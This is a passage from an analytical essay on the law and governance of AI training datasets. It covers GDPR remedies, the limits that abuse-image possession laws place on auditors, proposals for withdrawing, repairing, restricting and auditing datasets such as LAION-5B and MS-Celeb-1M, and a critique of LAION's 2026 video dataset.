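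European regulators can fine the developer, restrict its data processing or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If that data can't be erased separately, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The orders from the US Federal Trade Commission had a similar effect, but European regulators don't need to show that a company broke a promise to its users. People pictured in the dataset can complain even if they have never heard of the developer.

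The second row matters most for open models. The Board expects a business that built a product on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a violation. The business could not rely solely on the fact that Runway had released the model. The GDPR generally does not apply to an individual who runs a downloaded copy at home for private purposes.

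### Who may look for illegal images

The main legal problem with CSAM is that the ban on possessing it also deters people who want to remove it. US federal law has no exception for research. Possession is an offence only if the person knows about the material, so a researcher who unwittingly downloads an illegal picture among millions has not committed it. An auditor who sets out to find such pictures has a weaker defence, because the search shows that they expected to receive some.

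The federal possession law offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. This defence can protect a person who comes across an image by accident, but it would not have protected an auditor who downloaded even a small fraction of the 3,226 entries that Stanford flagged. Thiel's team avoided handling the images only because organisations that can legally do so helped it.

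British law is slightly more flexible about possession, because a "legitimate reason" is a defence. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court accepted that academic research could be such a reason but told courts to treat the claim sceptically. The defence does not cover "making" an image, and English courts have held that deliberately downloading an image counts as making it. A researcher could therefore lack a defence for downloading a file even with a legitimate reason to possess it.

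In November 2025 the UK government added a provision on AI testing to its Crime and Policing Bill. It allows ministers to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images of people without their consent. Previously, a tester who produced an abuse image would have committed an offence, so developers had to guess how well their safeguards worked.

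The provision is designed for testing models, not for auditing datasets. Authorised testers could find out what a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, but this would not tell them whether its developers had trained it on illegal images. Researchers searching a link table would still have to work as Thiel did.

In the United States, the most relevant proposal is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on how developers and data collectors can detect, remove and report CSAM in training datasets. Companies that followed the guidance would receive limited protection from liability. The Senate had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

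Protection from liability could persuade cautious companies to scan their data. Now, a company that finds illegal images must report them, and there is then a record that it possessed them. Protecting only prompt, well-documented scans would remove one reason not to look. But if the protection also covered a company that ran a minimal check and trained on whatever passed, victims would find it harder to sue over images that a better search would have caught.

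As introduced, the bill leaves screening voluntary and is aimed at those who build datasets or train models on them. LAION could have used such guidance in 2021, while it was collecting images. A university researcher who suspected a problem in someone else's dataset would need separate permission to examine it.

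## Proposals for governing training data, tested against these cases

The law leaves most decisions about a faulty dataset to its owner, and outsiders can rarely examine data that a company keeps private. Researchers and campaigners have proposed changes to how owners respond to audits and how developers collect and check data. Supporters of these proposals disagree most about whether such datasets should be open at all.

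### Withdraw the dataset and explain why

Luccioni and colleagues propose that owners who withdraw a dataset publish a six-part report. The last column of the table shows what each part could have contained for MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft removed without an announcement.

| Part of the report | What it covers | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasons | The risks, who bears them and for how long | Microsoft had not asked the people pictured |
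| 2. Execution and mitigation | How access will end, how users will hear of it, which derivatives are affected | A request to delete copies, and a list of cleaned versions such as MS1MV2 |
| 3. Appeals | Whom to contact to challenge the decision | Someone to replace the employee who had left |
| 4. Timeline | Dates for each step, sooner where harm is continuing | Immediate closure, and a date for users to stop |
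| 5. Later access | Who may still consult the data, and on what terms | Access for researchers checking whether newer datasets contain the same people |
| 6. Publication check | A conference rule that authors affirm they used no withdrawn data | A question that authors using the faces would have had to answer |

The report would go into a central directory, and each dataset would have a permanent identifier. Longjohn and colleagues suggest that dataset repositories keep a page for each identifier, with the report and the original documentation. Microsoft's licence would then have remained available after the website closed.

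Luccioni and colleagues illustrate the second part with an invented dataset of six million faces. The laboratory that built it had kept the email address of everyone who downloaded it, so it could ask them all to stop using the data. It also found a copy in another repository and asked the administrators to replace it with a notice within 30 days. Duke University had no record of who used DukeMTMC, so it could not have written to them. An owner therefore has to prepare for a withdrawal before releasing a dataset.

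The procedure would have made the most difference to researchers acting in good faith. Dai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that none of their datasets had been withdrawn, although one was a cleaned copy of the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M. A directory listing derivatives would have shown them the error.

Lawyers may object that an owner who explains a withdrawal is admitting fault. Luccioni and colleagues accept this and would let owners describe legal reasons in general terms. This is sensible, because users need the instructions more than the reasons. Microsoft could have told people to delete their copies without discussing European privacy law. Luccioni and colleagues also point out that US regulators can generally hold a company to a public promise to follow the procedure. This makes the promise more valuable, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to make one.

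Some owners will never write a report. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which covers datasets used to test AI systems, proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish lists of unsuitable datasets when the developers do not act. Such a group could have posted the notice that Microsoft did not, or a warning about CommonPool, whose curators did not reply to the dataset's auditors. The proposal asks these groups to be extra transparent because they have their own motives. An industry group might, for example, want to discredit a free dataset that competes with its members' data.

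A withdrawal notice doesn't delete existing copies of a dataset, and researchers kept using Tiny Images despite a clear notice. The conference check is therefore the most important part of the procedure, because it gives authors a reason to read the notice.

### Repair the dataset and publish the changes

LAION removed entries from LAION-5B and let users find the deletions by comparing the old table with the new one. LAION presents this as a way to give researchers a safer dataset instead of leaving them without one. Human Rights Watch (2024), which had criticised LAION over the photographs of children, wrote that the repair proved that developers can remove children's personal data from a training dataset. The same approach would have suited the labels in Tiny Images, because users could have made the deletions from a short list of categories.

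Users do not have to apply the corrections, however. Birhane and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field had largely ignored the removals that ImageNet's owners recommended in 2019. Repositories still offered models trained on the full dataset, Google's researchers had used the unfiltered version for new models, and the organisers of a 2021 competition explicitly allowed entrants to use it too. The makers of MONET did apply LAION's corrections, but that is little evidence of what everyone else with the old table has done.

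Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to assign a new version number whenever a file changes and to name a person responsible for each dataset. Reviewers could then ask which version of ImageNet an author had used, and competition organisers could more easily require the corrected one.

Publishing the changes can also show people where to find what the owner removed. LAION avoided this by deleting a few thousand illegal entries together with tens of millions of others. An owner who removes only one patient's photographs, at her request, has no other deletions to hide them among. The owner could handle such requests in batches, but the photographs would then stay in the dataset longer.

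### Keep the data, but restrict access

Crawford and Paglen, who criticised ImageNet's labels, also worried about datasets disappearing. In a passage that Peng and colleagues quote, they argue that if a dataset has shaped systems people encounter in everyday life, researchers must be able to "study and understand the worldview" it normalises. They called for ways to give future researchers access without perpetuating the harm, but did not design them.

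Birhane and colleagues took a similar position on LAION-400M. They commended LAION for giving outsiders a first look at the kind of data that large companies keep in their own data centres. But they concluded that releasing the dataset under a licence with few restrictions could do more harm than good, especially to marginalised people. They suggested that a non-commercial, research-only licence might be worth considering because it would give auditors time to study the data and develop better filters.

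Several older datasets already had restrictions of this kind, with poor results. Companies used MS-Celeb-1M despite its non-commercial licence, and others got Boult's photographs of students even though he required an application. An application form records who wanted the data, but it protects people only if someone refuses some of the applications.

Peng and colleagues recommend deciding access to riskier datasets case by case, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, a research competition that used data about American families. Auditors may not need copies of the data, since Stanford's team searched LAION-5B for illegal images without receiving any of them. An archive could similarly let approved researchers search captions and run classifiers on its computers.

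But whoever approves the researchers also decides who can find faults. A dataset owner worried about its reputation might have turned away a doctoral student like Birhane or an artist like Lapine. An independent archive would have less reason to refuse them, and it could offer a separate service for people to check whether they are in the data. Even then, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, restricting access does not settle the rights of people who never agreed to be included.

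### Share responsibility after release

Peng and colleagues argue that responsibility for a dataset should continue after its release, because nobody can foresee every use of it. They call this stewardship. Their main example is Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers released in 2007 as a hard test for face recognition. In 2010 the best system was 84.5% accurate, which was not enough for most products. By 2021 the figure was 99.9%, and companies were advertising their scores. The dataset's website did not warn against using it to judge commercial systems until 2019.

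The proposal divides the work among three groups:

- **Creators** would state whether a licence also covers trained models, forbid particular uses, and require permission for any derivative outside an approved list. They would revise these terms as uses changed.
- **Conferences** would ask authors to name their datasets, justify the choice and certify that they had followed the terms. They could also review plans for a dataset before anyone collected it.
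- **Users** would read the documentation and consider whether the data suits their purpose. Ciston (2025) also advises them to look for journalism about how others have used it.

Peng and colleagues separate responsibility from blame. A conference did not cause the harm done by DukeMTMC, but it can discourage use of the dataset by rejecting papers that rely on it. By the same principle, LAION should have helped Lapine even if the website was to blame for publishing her medical photographs.

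Advance review might have changed DukeMTMC itself. Reviewers could have compared a plan for the dataset with the team's ethics approval and caught the violation before filming began.

Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work is already undervalued and that more duties would discourage it further. The researchers acknowledge this tension and propose rewarding dataset work better, for example with special conference tracks. Better rewards may persuade a university group to take on more duties, but they don't solve the problem of staff who move on, as at Microsoft. A repository with permanent staff is better placed to look after a dataset for twenty years.

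Creators also often don't know who their users are. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets they intended to be fair. Some said they could not track use and that citations were a poor substitute. Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to people willing to cooperate. It would reach researchers who publish, but probably not police forces or companies that train on a downloaded copy without disclosing it.

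### Collect only with consent or a licence

Asking people for consent before adding their images to a dataset gives them a chance to refuse. This would have been practical for Duke's team and for Boult, who each recorded no more than about 2,000 people on their own campuses. The Chicago Face Database, which used paid volunteers, shows that it can be done.

The cost is far higher for web-scale datasets. LAION estimated in 2021, in a passage quoted by Birhane and colleagues, that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion picture-text pairs. Paying one cent for each of a billion pictures would cost $10 million, or 2,000 times as much, not counting the cost of finding the people in them and explaining what they were agreeing to. For a dataset the size of LAION-5B, the payments alone would come to $58.5 million, which a large technology company could afford but a small non-profit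 could not.

The curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed described the labour behind such figures. One spent two years downloading items by hand because the source did not allow automated collection. Another offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label scans and still struggled to recruit them. Collecting pictures in regions with few smartphones might require handing out phones first, and a poorly translated consent form can lead to a breach of contract. One curator doubted that developers would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large.

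A consent requirement could also favour companies that already have billions of users' photographs. In 2024 Meta was obtaining permission to train on its users' posts by changing its privacy policy, according to *Human Rights Watch*, a heise online article on the Brazilian children's photographs. If that counts as consent, the rule would mainly keep out Meta's smaller competitors. To protect people, it would have to require consent that is specific and easy to refuse.

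Licences are easier to collect than consent because photographers often attach them in advance, but they give the photographer's permission, not that of the person pictured. Harvey's *Creative Commons Biometrics* describes how researchers came to treat Creative Commons licences as making pictures "free and legal for all", often ignoring the licences' conditions. IBM followed similar reasoning when it built Diversity in Faces.

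It is therefore reasonable to require consent for datasets of faces and for test sets, which need hundreds or thousands of people. Some of the curators had moved towards small test sets for similar reasons. Requiring consent for a general dataset of billions of pictures would in effect ban everyone except the largest companies from building one.

### Screen the data, and let auditors into closed collections

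Hong and colleagues argue that correcting a widely used dataset may be more effective than correcting each model trained on it, comparing the dataset to a root and the models to leaves. LAION-5B fits this comparison well. If LAION had checked hashes when it first downloaded the pictures, Stable Diffusion's developers would have avoided training on the known abuse images the check caught, without having to do anything themselves.

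Screening for other faults is harder, because filters can keep the wrong material. Birhane and colleagues used CLIP to score two captions for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so its filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the insulting one. They chose the example to make a point, and it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI's filter for sexual images, which removed images of women more often than images of men, is stronger evidence that screening can distort a dataset.

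These faults are a reason to test filters and publish the results. CommonPool's curators did this for their face-blurring tool, so outsiders could estimate how many faces it had missed. LAION gave no comparable error rate for the keyword filter it used to catch child abuse images.

Screening also needs people, and the work can hurt them. Birhane and colleagues report that those who examined LAION-400M experienced nausea, headaches and discomfort, and worked away from their offices to avoid exposing coworkers to the images. They also contrast the low cost of crawling the web with the slow and poorly funded work of cleaning up afterwards.

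Companies can screen their own data, as Amazon did in 2025, but outsiders then have to trust the result. Human Rights Watch notes that it could study LAION-5B only because the dataset was open, and that privately built datasets "continue to go unexamined". One remedy is to let independent auditors work inside the company. The public audits suggest what they would need:

| Task | What the auditor needs | Earlier example |
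|---|---|---|
| Estimate how common something is | A random sample that the auditor draws, not the company | Résumés in CommonPool |
| Find rare material | Searches of captions, addresses and picture content | Ultrasounds in LAION-400M |
| Find known illegal images | Results of matching against child-protection lists | LAION-5B |
| Get images taken down | The address each file came from | Missing from Amazon's reports |
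| Check that a deletion took effect | Records of which data each model trained on | Hard to tell from a model's output |

Developers would probably object that their choice of data is a trade secret, but an auditor can keep the list of sources confidential and publish only the counts, the methods and what the company did about the findings. The auditor's independence is a harder problem, since a company that selects and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead. Auditors would also see private pictures that few people had seen before, so they should receive search results where possible and open files only when necessary.

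### Does penalising open datasets reward secrecy?

Nearly everything known about the faults in training data comes from datasets that outsiders could open. LAION published its table and, as a result, faced a lawsuit, a worldwide scandal and eight months of repairs. A company that trained on the same web pages without publishing one would probably have avoided all three. If regulators and critics pursue only what they can see, the safest choice for developers is to disclose nothing. They would still use people's pictures, but fewer of those people would find out.

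Critics of open release respond that it spreads harm that can't be undone, because corrections can't reach every downloaded copy. Hong and colleagues report half a million downloads of DataComp's datasets in October 2024 alone. A passport in a company's private collection is a risk if the company is careless or its model memorises the picture, but in a public dataset any stranger can search for it. Openness also helped the auditors more directly than it helped the people pictured, many of whom still don't know they were included.

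The cases support both arguments. Openness made the faults in LAION-5B discoverable, but it also made MS-Celeb-1M impossible to take back. Outsiders only need to inspect a dataset to find its faults, while the lasting damage comes from letting everyone copy it. Rules could therefore require inspection of all large training datasets, open or closed, without requiring anyone to publish them. A hash check and a record of sources would take LAION and Google about the same effort per picture. Applying the same rules to open and closed datasets would remove much of the advantage of secrecy, though open datasets would still attract more critics.

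Applying the same rules to open and private datasets would not make open release safe. Someone who publishes a dataset cannot correct every copy later, so they have a stronger reason than a private developer to check the data before release.

### LAION's Big Video Dataset

In August 2026, LAION and several German research institutes released a dataset that tests how far these lessons have been adopted. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) describes extracting 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl, trying to download 130 million of the videos and obtaining 80 million. These run for 13.5 million hours, which would take one person about 6,500 years of full-time work to watch. YouTube supplied 97.1%, and the largest category is "People & Blogs", with 22%.

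*LAION Big Video Dataset*, by Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, gives the same reason for releasing its data that LAION gave for its image datasets. Its ethics statement says that a small number of mostly proprietary companies increasingly hold such data, which limits independent research. The paper releases the dataset "exclusively for research purposes and not for commercial use", which is stricter than LAION-5B's licence and close to what Birhane and colleagues suggested in 2021.

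| Problem in an earlier dataset | What the makers of the video dataset report |
|---|---|
| LAION-5B's licence allowed commercial use | Research use only |
| Anyone could download all of MS-Celeb-1M | Full videos only for research institutions that accept the terms; clips and frames openly available |
| LAION-5B's users needed addresses to apply corrections | Addresses and metadata for every subset |
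| LAION released LAION-5B without a hash check | No safety filters beyond the platforms' own moderation |
| CommonPool's blurring missed many faces | No mention of blurring |
| Nobody told the people pictured | No mention of notifying anyone |

LAION has also changed what it distributes. It used to publish only addresses, and it told users that any dataset containing images must be someone else's reconstruction. LAION's *Dataset Versions* now lists collections of 55 million video clips and 300 million still frames on Hugging Face, with the media files included. That doesn't quite match LAION's announcement, which mentions captions and metadata but not these files.

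If LAION distributes the files, deleting a video from YouTube no longer removes it from the dataset. With LAION-5B, the owner of a website could at least stop future downloads. But LAION can now delete the files itself, and it could regularly check the original addresses and remove any video that is no longer there.

Hochlehnert and colleagues say they added no safety filters because the three platforms already moderate harmful content. That argument is stronger here than it would have been for LAION-5B, whose pictures came from all over the web. But moderators enforce a platform's rules, and an ordinary video of a child's birthday doesn't break them. Moderation also takes time, so if YouTube removes an abusive video a month after LAION copied it, LAION still has the copy.

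The paper also describes no step to exclude unlisted videos, like the one whose still Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B. To keep its downloads working, the team used a residential proxy network, which sends requests through home internet connections so that they look like those of ordinary viewers. In the ethics statement, the team asks users to respect the platforms' terms, which seems inconsistent with downloading 80 million videos this way.

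Lack of computing power doesn't explain the missing checks. The team ran a captioning model on all 300 million frames, which took 12,200 hours of processor time. A safety classifier is usually much smaller, so running one would probably have added little to that time.

People examined some clips by hand, but only to judge the machine-written captions. Of 134 video captions, they found 106 accurate, 25 with minor errors and three with major ones. An audio check of the same size also found 106 accurate. Even if the reviewers had searched a random 134 of the 55 million clips for private material and found none, more than a million clips could still have contained some.

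The ethics statement warns about bias and stereotypes and asks users to respect the rights of content creators, but it doesn't mention people who appear in someone else's video. LAION publishes separate terms of use and a privacy policy, but these cannot replace a search for the material. LAION has learned from criticism of its licence but seems to have learned less from its experience with illegal images, even though it had the files this time and already worked with organisations that could help check them.

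### What other developers disclose

LAION still tells outsiders much more than most companies do. Anyone can look up a YouTube address in its list. Some companies used to make similar checks possible. In 2022 Meta named the datasets behind its video generator Make-A-Video, among them 10 million preview clips scraped from the stock agency Shutterstock. Because of that disclosure, Willison (2022) could build a search engine for the clips, which photographers and film-makers could use to check for their own work without asking Meta.

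By 2024 the largest developers were describing their data in much broader terms. Google said it used all available content on the internet, and OpenAI mostly said nothing, heise online reported. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company had trained its video generator Sora on freely available data, including material from Facebook and Instagram, but she was less sure about YouTube. Outsiders could not use such statements to find a particular video or check whether the statements were accurate.

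The training-data summaries that the EU now requires should improve on this. A company that trained on YouTube would probably have to list the site, but not the individual videos.
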